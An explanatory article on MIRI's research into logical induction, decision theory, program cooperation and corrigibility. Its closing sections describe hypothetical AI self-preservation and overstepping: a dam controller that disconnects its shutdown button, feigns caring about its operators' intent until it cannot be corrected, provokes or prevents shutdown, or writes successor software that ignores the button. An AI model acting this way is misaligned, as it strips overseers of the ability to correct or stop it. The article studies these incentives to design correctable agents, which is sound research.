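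Updating beliefs on each new proof in the usual Bayesian way has a different weakness, which is that someone can greatly change your views by choosing which correct proofs to show you. Suppose you give A a 50% chance, and then learn that A implies B, an unrelated statement you also thought 50% likely. This rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, so A drops to 1/3. If you learn that A also implies a similar statement C, A drops to 1/5, and after ten such proofs it is at about 0.1%. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that a broad class of reasoners can be pushed as far as one likes in this way. It also suggests a real example, that people may believe the axiom of choice less after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut into pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size.

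A later post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, describes a lottery without this fault. In it, truths arrive at random, and every undecided statement has some chance of coming next. If a statement has a 1% chance of arriving next as true and a 1% chance of arriving next as false, its probability stays between 1% and 99% until something settles it, whatever proofs appear in the meantime.

### A market in statements

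Five MIRI researchers, Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor, developed the approach that combined most of the desired properties. They treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day, the market sets new prices and a slow, reliable process adds some proved theorems to a public list. For example, the list on day *n* might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

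Traders look at the prices and buy or sell. Each trader is an efficient computer program, meaning that its running time on day *n* is at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². Garrabrant and colleagues called a market a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it, roughly meaning that none can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount.

"Logical Induction" measures a trader's gains by calculating what its cash and shares would be worth under every way of marking statements true or false that the public list of proven statements has not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if, over time and across all these cases, the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A trader who doubles the stake after each loss doesn't count, because its possible debt has no limit.

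The simplest example is a market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day. Once the statement appears on the public list, each new share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the list shows that at least one of two statements is true, but nobody will ever prove which. If one costs 20 cents and the other 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 altogether and are worth at least $10. The market can avoid such losses only if the two prices eventually add up to at least $1.

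This is a more lenient version of the Dutch book test. A reasoner failed the original test if a bookmaker who knew more mathematics could beat it, but the new version considers only bookmakers with limited time to think.

### A trade on the digits of π

An efficient trader has time to calculate the *n*th digit of π by day *n*, so a logical inductor must learn those digits exactly. To get digits that nobody could calculate in time, Garrabrant and colleagues used positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. With both inputs set to the day number, the usual form of the function gives 3, 7 and 61 on the first three days, and on the fourth a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the universe. Each day the market prices the statement that the digit of π at that day's position is a 7.

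Suppose the market keeps pricing these statements at 5 cents, though a tenth of them are true. One trader follows this plan:

1. Buy a full share if the price is 6 cents or less, and nothing if it is 8 cents or more. In between, buy a fraction that shrinks steadily, such as half a share at 7 cents.
2. Never hold more than one share whose digit is still unsettled.
3. When a digit is settled, collect $1 if it is a 7, and then buy again.

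After 100 purchases the trader has spent $5. About ten of the digits were 7s, so it has received about $10, a gain of about $5. It gains about 5 cents more, on average, with each later purchase, and it never has much money at risk. If the market priced the statements at 15 cents, another trader could profit by selling shares, taking in $15 for every 100 and paying out about $10.

To avoid being exploited, the market must bring its price for each new digit closer and closer to 10 cents. This works without assuming that the digits are spread evenly, because there are traders for every possible frequency. Those who expect 20% of the digits to be 7s will push the price up, lose money on average and use up their budgets.

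The result assumes that no efficient method can use the information available that day to pick out a set of these digits with unusually many or few 7s. If there were such a pattern, some trader would find it and the prices would have to reflect it.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

Prices depend on what traders do, and traders look at the prices before deciding, so suitable prices may not always exist. Consider a statement that means "the market will price this statement below 50 cents today". A trader who buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise will profit whatever the price is. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allowed only traders whose orders change smoothly with the price. If such a trader buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 cents, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

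An example with two traders shows how the prices settle. The first buys a number of shares equal to 0.6 minus the price in dollars, and sells if that number is negative. The second does the same with 0.3, but trades half as much. At 50 cents, the first buys 0.1 of a share and the second sells 0.1, so the orders cancel. The price is a weighted average of the traders' opinions, 0.6 and 0.3, with twice as much weight on the first.

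The algorithm works like this each day:

1. Add the next trader from an endless list that includes every efficient one.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down any order that could lose more than the budget.
3. Combine all the copies into one large trader, halving the weight for each place further down the list and for each extra dollar of budget.
4. Search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whichever statements turn out to be true.

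A theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that step 4 succeeds. The large trader's total gain is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. This also limits every individual trader's gain. For example, the copy of the third trader with a $2 budget has a weight of 1/2⁵, or 1/32. All the other copies together can cost the large trader at most $2. Since the large trader never gains more than $1, this copy can never gain more than $3 × 32 = $96. Traders further down the list have higher but still finite limits.

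### What follows from one rule

Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties that people had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have two of them: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. They then proved that ten more follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed.

The price of every statement converges, because if it kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices are coherent, so they define a probability distribution over complete theories.

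Market prices can also become accurate before a proof is available. For example, a program might take longer and longer to run as its input grows but always print 0, 1 or 2, even though nobody can prove in general that it will. From some point on, the market prices "it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*" close to $1 by day *n*, however long the program would take. If the price stayed at 98 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the program to finish and collect 2 cents of profit. The prices of the three separate answers also eventually add up to about $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many formulas without proof. Hardy had checked many of them and so had reason to trust the ones he had not checked.

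The market is well calibrated in a qualified sense. If the share of true statements among those it prices at around 80 cents settles, it settles at about 80%. The share may never settle if the statements come in batches that are true or false together, with each batch ten times the size of the one before. A reasoner may then be right to give each statement 50%, but that estimate will look far too low after a true batch and far too high after a false one.

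The price of a statement that the axioms leave undecided never ends up at $0 or $1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents when the price had halved, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total but could own any number of shares, all of which might pay out because nobody can disprove the statement.

The most important results for MIRI were about self-knowledge. In the long run a logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own current prices, although this exposes it to paradoxes. For statements of the form "the market will price this statement below 80 cents on day *n*", its prices approach 80 cents so closely that traders can't predict which side they will fall on. The system from MIRI's 2012 workshop handled such statements similarly, but no computer could run it.

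A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Conditional on assigning a statement a probability of at least 95% tomorrow, it assigns the statement roughly 95% or more today. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proofs from reasoning this way about proofs it has not yet seen. The inductor avoids this obstacle because its trust is approximate, and it still expects its later beliefs to be wrong about some paradoxical statements. But the result covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, and a dam controller would also have to trust a different machine to act well.

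### How soon, and at what cost?

Almost all of these guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can say in general how long that is. Suppose a program could compute a day by which the price of any provable statement would reach any given level below $1. You could then test whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking its price against these deadlines. If the statement is provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price would eventually miss a deadline, because the price of an unprovable statement stays a fixed distance below $1. This would be a general method for deciding what is provable, and Church and Turing showed in 1936 that none exists.

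Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor remains one if you set all its prices to zero on day 23, or even give it bad prices for its first million days. Meeting the criterion therefore doesn't guarantee good prices on any particular day. MIRI had argued for theory because the first serious mistake might be a catastrophe, but a logical inductor can make any finite number of mistakes.

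The algorithm is also extremely slow. To find each day's prices, it tries possible price lists one after another and checks each against every combination of true and false for the statements. With 30 statements, there are about a billion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and did not intend anyone to use it.

MIRI's researchers hoped logical induction would be useful in the way that Solomonoff's ideal predictor had been. Neither can be run in practice, but Solomonoff's basic idea of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in practical statistics. Logical induction adds the idea that a trader can improve the whole system by spotting an inconsistency, even if it knows nothing about the subject. The researchers suggested trying a small set of simple traders in a limited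 field, and left open whether that would work well.

### Did it make AI safer?

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped to give engineers an ideal method to use as a standard when judging a machine that reasons about itself. Formal logic handles self-reference badly, and probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty, so neither had provided such a method. Logical induction was an advance toward this goal because it showed that many of the desirable properties people had been listing for decades could hold together and follow from one rule. Soares later used it as his model example of what he called deconfusion.

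It is harder to show that the ideal is relevant to the AI systems people build. In comments that Open Philanthropy published in 2016, a MIRI researcher disputed a summary of the institute's views. According to the summary, MIRI believed that sound practical reasoning would resemble logical proof, so anything that obstructs proofs would obstruct practical reasoners too. The researcher replied that the systems MIRI had in mind need not be any more like theorem-provers than people are. Logical induction fits that reply fairly well, since it learns from experience and treats proofs as evidence. The statements it assigns probabilities to could even be about the pixels in a webcam image. But engineers still have no way to measure how far a trained neural network falls short of a logical inductor, so the comparison gives no guarantee about the network.

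MIRI's researchers did not claim to have fully solved the problem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, calls it a "partial solution", and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as "an early attempt". Work on it continued, and it was still part of Demski and his colleagues' plans for tiling in 2025.

### Beliefs without decisions

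Even an efficient logical inductor would not be an agent. It has no way of choosing which statements to work on, so if you wanted its probability for Goldbach's conjecture, you could not tell it to concentrate on statements that bear on the conjecture. It also has no goals and takes no actions.

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped the theory would help answer what would follow if something false were true, a question that matters for choosing actions. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, logic allows any answer, because everything follows from a contradiction. A logical inductor probably has reasonable beliefs about such cases while the proof is still far off, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not prove that it does. A dam controller that runs a fixed program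 faces the same problem when it considers an action it will not take. Given its code and inputs, the program can have only one output, so asking what would happen if it chose differently means asking about something mathematically impossible.

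## What did decision theory have to do with building a safe AI?

A fixed program can give only one output, but it has to compare several actions to choose well. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked what it means to say that something "would happen if the agent did X" when the agent is a program that will in fact do Y.

In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares illustrates the problem with a few lines of code that describe a whole universe. An agent in it can output One, Two or Three, which lead to a low, a medium and a high payoff. The agent mistakenly believes that Two leads to the high payoff, so it outputs Two. Anyone reading the code would say that the agent should have output Three, but the code always outputs Two, so an output of Three is as impossible as 1 + 1 equaling 3.

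MIRI wanted a procedure that, given a description of any world and an agent in it, would identify the agent's best action. MIRI would accept a procedure far too slow to run, like Shannon's search of the full chess tree.

### Playing against a copy

Philosophers had two main ways of filling in "what would happen". Under one, evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own action as evidence and picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes how someone could exploit such an agent. A share-trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the AI from its code. She asks it for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse.

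Once the AI has her message, paying would be good news, because it would mean there was no scandal, so the AI pays. But the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, and an AI of this kind would receive the message and lose $100 million in 99.6% of cases.

An agent that follows causal decision theory would refuse, because it considers only what its action would cause. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) defines the theory as choosing actions that causally promote desirable outcomes, even if those actions are also signs of bad things they do not cause. Causal decision theory is the standard theory among academics, but it fails in different cases.

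Suppose two deterministic programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating, and each knows that the other is its exact copy. If both cooperate, each scores 2, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0.

A causal agent reasons that its choice cannot affect its copy in another room. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating then has an expected score of 2p, and defecting has an expected score of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so the agent and its copy both defect. Each scores 1, when each would have scored 2 if both had cooperated.

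Many philosophers think that defecting is rational here, because each program does better by defecting whatever the other does. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that if you could reprogram one of the two after the copying, you should make it defect. But if you are writing the code that both will run, you should make it cooperate.

Cooperating still does better on average if the opponent is not an exact copy but matches the agent's choice 90% of the time. Cooperating then earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein expected AIs to face such situations because people can read and copy a program. An AI's own programmers, for example, might predict its behaviour with 90% accuracy and use the prediction to decide how to treat it.

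### Why the agent would rewrite itself

Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory can rewrite its code on Monday. Someone copies it on Tuesday, each copy can rewrite itself on Wednesday, and the copies play the prisoner's dilemma on Thursday. On Monday the agent sees that a rewrite would cause both copies to cooperate, which would earn it 2 instead of 1, so it rewrites itself to stop following causal decision theory.

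If the agent misses that chance, it will not rewrite itself on Wednesday. By then the rewrite would affect only one of the copies, so the agent prefers to defect. Its goals are the same on both days, but its method of choosing gives different answers depending on when the agent uses it.

This also limits what the agent would turn itself into. On Monday it has reason to become an agent that takes account of any prediction its rewrite could influence, but not of predictions made from an older version of its code.

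Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the consequence with a blackmailer who has stolen the agent's original code. She can release a virus that will cost them both $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is confident the agent will pay. After the theft, but before she decides, the agent can rewrite itself to always refuse.

If its original code would lead it to take this chance, she could see that by studying the code, and she would leave it alone. But a causal agent assumes the rewrite cannot affect her prediction. If the virus is coming anyway, being able to pay will save it $50 million, so it turns the rewrite down. If it were certain that she expected it to pay, it would even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite. She can predict all this, so she releases the virus.

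Decision theory bears on reflective stability because an AI may replace the method it uses to make decisions. Suppose engineers prove that an AI is safe, and the proof relies on the AI choosing by causal decision theory. Once the AI foresees that others will predict its choices, it has reason to replace that method, and the proof may not cover the replacement.

### Choosing as an algorithm

Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in a 2010 paper. A causal agent imagines its physical action changing while everything the action does not cause stays the same. A timeless agent instead imagines its algorithm giving a different output, and every other copy of the algorithm giving that output too. When it plays against its copy, it compares a score of 2 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect, so it cooperates, even without caring about the copy's score. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived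 at the same idea independently.

A timeless agent still looks at its situation first, then picks the best action for it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, proposed dropping the first step. The main example in Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*, is a game in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads.

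Suppose the agent starts with $100. An agent that would pay has nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse has $100 either way. Dai's agent therefore hands over the money on heads, although it knows the coin has landed and it will get nothing back. A causal agent would refuse, but before the toss it would want to be an agent that pays.

Dai's approach became known as updateless decision theory, because the agent chooses without first ruling out the possibilities that its observations contradict. In ordinary cases this makes no difference. In Dai's second example, the agent predicts each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best plan is to give red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, exactly as an agent that updates on the evidence would.

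*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a later version in which the agent compares whole policies, chooses the best one before looking at its input, and then follows it. Dai left open how the agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics and how to translate goals about the physical world into goals about programs. Both problems reappeared in MIRI's 2014 agenda.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) restated this family of ideas for philosophers. A functional agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that both depend on the same function. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other.

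In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. An agent using functional decision theory treats its choice and her prediction as results of the same calculation. It expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. An agent using causal decision theory takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and usually gets $1,000.

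In one thought experiment, a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes if it enjoys smoking, because whether it has the lesion does not depend on a prediction of its decision.

The theories differ in what the agent imagines changing when it considers a different action:

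| Theory | What the agent imagines changing | Against its copy | After heads in Dai's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Everything its action is evidence about | Cooperates | Refuses |
| Causal | Its action and whatever that causes | Defects | Refuses |
| Timeless | Its algorithm's output, given what it has seen | Cooperates | Refuses |
| Updateless | Its algorithm's output, whatever it has seen | Cooperates | Pays |
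| Functional | Its decision function's output and all that depends on it | Cooperates | Pays |

Functional agents also resist blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1 million in damage, but only targets victims she predicts will pay. If she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000 every time. The functional agent therefore refuses even after receiving the threat, and would start paying only if her error rate rose above 0.1%.

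Yudkowsky and Soares said they knew of no "fair" problem in which a functional agent would want to rewrite itself. Demski and his colleagues later used "fair" in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares had no exact definition of fairness. It isn't enough for a problem to depend only on actions, because a game that punishes anyone who acts like a particular functional agent meets that condition and is still clearly rigged against that agent.

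### Imagining the impossible

All of these proposals need some account of what would follow if a program gave an output that it cannot give. MIRI called this the problem of logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein described one attempt to solve it with formal proofs. The procedure starts with the best possible outcome and goes through the actions one by one, looking for a proof that "if the agent takes this action, this outcome follows". It selects the first action for which it finds such a proof. If it finds none, it moves on to the next-best outcome.

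The procedure can recommend the action with the lowest payoff, as it does in Soares's tiny universe. The code always outputs Two, so one can prove that it does not output One. Because anything follows from a false statement, the procedure can also prove that "if the agent outputs One, the payoff is high", so it recommends One.

This particular fault disappears when the procedure is judging the same agent that runs it. If such an agent proved that it would never take some action, it would also have a proof that the action leads to the best outcome, so it would take the action. That would contradict the first proof, so if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. But this does not explain what the best action is for other agents, or for agents that deal in probabilities.

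Better prediction can also hurt an agent of this kind. Suppose a person and a program each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person has heard that the program can predict people perfectly, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, since anything higher would earn it nothing.

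Yudkowsky and Soares avoided the proofs by giving the agent a diagram of what depends on its decision function. The agent changes the function's output in the diagram and follows the arrows to see what else changes. They admitted that nobody knew how to work out such a diagram from observation, and called this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the theory. The theory therefore gives clear answers only in puzzles where a person has already drawn the diagram.

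### Programs that read each other's code

MIRI made more definite progress on the narrower question of whether programs that can read each other's code could cooperate safely. If each program runs the other to see what it does, neither ever finishes. The programs could instead cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, but then adding a comment to one program's code would make the two defect.

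Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program they called FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit it unless arithmetic proves something false. When it plays against itself, it might seem that both cooperating and both defecting would be consistent, but Löb's theorem settles the matter:

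1. Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If C has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so C will be true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code, so arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can then prove C itself.
5. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which stops the dam controller from trusting its successor, also lets two programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The programs can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

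FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and score 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. The researchers looked for a sense in which one such program is best, but ran into several obstacles.

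These programs can search for proofs of any length. Andrew Critch of MIRI extended the result to programs with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) used the same theorem to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium, meaning neither side would gain by switching programs. These results require each program to see the other's real code. They also concern programs written to search for proofs, so they do not show how an ordinary AI should choose.

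A related result dealt with agents that have to predict each other. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs playing this game cannot both predict each other perfectly, because whichever one was going to lose would change its choice. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagined a device that answers questions such as "is the probability that this program outputs 1 more than one half?" If the probability is exactly one half, the device may answer at random. A program that asks about itself and does the opposite therefore outputs 1 half the time, without contradiction.

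Agents with such a device can treat other agents as ordinary parts of their surroundings, which Hutter's AIXI could not do with agents as powerful as itself. But Fallenstein and colleagues gave their agents causal decision theory and assumed a model of what each action would lead to. Their agents play the equilibria of standard game theory, so they would defect against copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. A program can approach the answers of some of these devices by repeatedly revising its guesses. But all the agents must use the same device, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) finds that assumption hard to justify.

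### What philosophers objected to

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. He published his objections in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considered it insane to refuse to pay a blackmailer who wants $1 to keep a ruinous secret. He argued that once you are being blackmailed, it is irrelevant that people who refuse to pay are rarely blackmailed. He added that neither side could prove its judgement right from neutral premises.

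Schwarz also questioned the claim that functional agents do better. Someone who has already received the letter does better by paying, and the functional agent does better only if you also count the letters it never receives. William MacAskill, another philosopher, made a similar objection in 2019 with a harsher example. You must take one of two boxes: the left one contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right one costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. A functional agent takes the left box and dies.

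Defenders reply that an agent with this policy will almost never find a bomb, so it nearly always saves $100. Both sides accept these numbers, but the philosophers ask what someone in front of the bomb should do, while MIRI asked what kind of agent to build before anyone has made a prediction. Schwarz agreed that an engineer might reasonably ask MIRI's question, but pointed out that an engineer would avoid building agents that use functional decision theory in a world that punished them.

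He suggested that an engineer could instead build a causal agent that cares about others. Suppose each program in the copy dilemma values the other's score as much as its own. Cooperating then gives a combined score of 4 rather than 3 if the other program cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if it defects, so a causal agent cooperates. This is a good answer for ordinary life, where people can be raised to be kind or proud, but it is less useful to someone who wants a machine to pursue a given goal, because it works by changing the goal.

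Schwarz's most serious complaint was about logical counterfactuals. When mathematicians suppose something false, they derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. If an agent using functional decision theory did that, it could conclude anything about a choice it will not make. Yudkowsky and Soares regarded this as a technical difficulty, since people reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But people's ability to do this does not tell us what rule the agent should follow, and without such a rule the theory cannot completely define a good decision.

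MIRI's researchers had a better answer to the charge that their agents wrongly believe they can control the past. A deterministic agent that follows causal decision theory also imagines actions it will not take. If an agent cannot meaningfully "control" the output of its decision function, it cannot meaningfully control its physical action either.

In 2023 Dai also expressed doubts, writing that updateless decision theory had shown the subject to be more puzzling than people had thought, and that MIRI had been wrong to present its version as a clear advance. One of his puzzles involves a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, who play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs without knowing who is who. If nine in ten are updateless, an updateless agent expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The causal agents defect and average 0.9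 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so they do better than the updateless agents, though only because the updateless agents cooperate.

### Could the AI work it out for itself?

Soares and Fallenstein argued that an AI's makers could not count on it to solve these problems for them. A capable AI would have reason to improve how it makes decisions, but it would judge any improvement by its existing method. A causal agent would fix the faults that causal reasoning can detect, such as losing to a future copy of itself. It would keep the others, as it does when it turns down protection from the blackmailer with its original code. This resembles Gandhi's refusal of the pill, except that the AI would be preserving a flaw in how it chooses.

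MIRI's researchers also considered asking the AI to find the decision theory that people would choose if they had more time to think. That would avoid the need for a full theory in advance, but people would have to trust the AI to make that first decision well. Even if they settled for causal decision theory, someone would still have to specify which part of the world counts as the agent's action when the agent is made of transistors that can overheat or break.

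The reply shows that a causal AI would not repair itself completely, but it is less clear how much harm the remaining flaw would do. The flaw matters when someone predicts the AI from code older than its first rewrite. The AI's makers would have that code, and so would anyone who stole it from them. Soares and Fallenstein did not estimate how often this would happen. They also acknowledged that no real machine could follow causal decision theory exactly, and used the theory to show what a practical system might be approximating. The argument is therefore weaker for an AI whose choices do not closely follow any one theory.

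In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), MIRI rated its progress on decision theory as 3 out of 5, or "modest", for each of the previous three years, and predicted another 3. Counterfactuals and reflective stability were still on its list of central problems. Later that year it presented decision theory as one part of embedded agency, the study of agents that exist within the world they reason about.

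## Why was willingness to be corrected treated as a separate problem from good values?

An agent that reliably pursues whatever goal its makers give it will pursue a mistaken goal just as reliably. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI therefore also asked for an agent that cooperates while its programmers fix its design. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong made this a separate research problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with whatever its makers regard as a correction.

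They argued that people will give advanced AIs complicated goals, and that programmers are unlikely to specify such goals perfectly on the first try. A programmer who finds a bug in an ordinary program can stop the program and change it. But a capable agent with the wrong goal has the same reason to protect it that Gandhi had to refuse the pill.

Suppose the programmers wanted the dam controller to protect both the town and the farms downstream, but wrote only the town into its goal. The controller could learn exactly what they had intended and still have a reason to stop them from adding the farms, or to act as if it cared about the farms until nobody could correct it.

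People need to correct an agent when its goal is wrong, so its willingness to accept correction can't depend on its goal being right. MIRI's researchers therefore did not want to leave correction until someone had worked out good values. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to make an agent corrigible would be reason enough to give up on a project. They expected four things of a corrigible agent:

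- it at least tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off;
- it does not deceive or manipulate its programmers;
- it repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault;
- it keeps itself correctable as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to mislead its programmers, rather than one penalised for each kind of bad behaviour, such as lying or blocking its shutdown button. A penalised agent would still have an incentive to mislead them, they argued, so it would look for ways of doing so that fell outside their definition of lying. Even if the search failed, they thought it unwise to build a machine that was searching for ways to harm its makers. They compared the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

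### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues studied correction by imagining an agent with a shutdown button. They did not expect anyone to control a real AI this way, but the case was simple enough to put into equations. Making a weak program stop at the press of a button is easy, but it becomes difficult once the agent can think of disabling the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building a helper that has no button.

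They looked for a utility function that would give the agent five properties:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or get anyone else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model the agent acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions: U_N, the normal one, is their first and possibly flawed attempt at stating what they want, and U_S, the shutdown one, rewards shutting down safely. The simplest way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

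Suppose the dam controller gets 10 points from normal operation and 2 points from shutting down, and assigns a 50% probability to its operators pressing the button. Its expected score is 6 points. If it can disconnect the button by giving up 1 point, it will get 9 points for certain, so it disconnects the button.

Raising the score for shutting down to 20 causes the opposite problem. The controller now expects 15 points, but it can get 19 if making sure the operators press the button takes 1 point's worth of effort. If it cannot reach the button, it might do something alarming so that they shut it down.

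### Utility indifference

Armstrong had proposed a way to remove both incentives, called utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives a compensating term, f, whenever someone presses the button:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If somebody presses it, U = U_S + f.
- f = (expected U_N if nobody presses the button) − (expected U_S if somebody does).

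For the dam controller, f is 10 − 2 = 8. The controller now expects 10 points if nobody presses the button and 2 + 8 = 10 if somebody does. Disconnecting the button would give it 9 points instead of 10, so it leaves the button alone. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button. By then it will get the 8 points whatever it does next, so it compares only the shutdown scores, which might be 2 for stopping and 0 for carrying on.

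The agent has to calculate f separately for each first action it considers. If the controller's prospects improved until normal operation was worth 50 points, a fixed term of 8 would give it only 10 points for shutting down, and it would again have a strong reason to resist. With the term adjusted to 48, shutting down and normal operation are both worth 50 points.

Soares and colleagues proved that this agent will not give up any expected score, however little, merely to change the chance that somebody presses the button. But because it always expects the same score whether or not somebody presses the button, its overall expected score is always the score it would expect if nobody did. It therefore chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press it.

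One consequence is that it doesn't care whether the button works. Suppose the controller is writing software for new gate machinery. Software that obeys the button takes a little longer to write, so normal operation is worth 9.9 points instead of 10. Software that ignores the button would be disastrous in a shutdown, with a shutdown score of −1,000. The compensating term hides the difference:

| Software | If nobody presses the button | If somebody presses it |
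|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 2 + 7.9 = 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 |

The controller chooses the software that ignores the button, and would do so however low the shutdown score was. This choice breaks the fourth requirement, but it follows directly from the fifth if the fifth means that the agent acts exactly as its normal goal recommends until somebody presses the button.

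The agent can also have an incentive to use the button to avoid bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score given that the button isn't pressed is 10. The compensating term makes the case where the button is pressed worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

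Similarly, an agent without access to its button might commit to doing something destructive whenever its luck is bad, so that people shut it down in those cases. It might also interfere with operators who tend to shut it down after good news. Soares and colleagues compared this behavior to evidential decision theory and hoped that a better account of "what would happen if" might fix it. They thought the agent's indifference to its own safety machinery would be harder to fix. Armstrong's version avoided that fault, but his agent acted as if it had false beliefs and could accept bad gambles.

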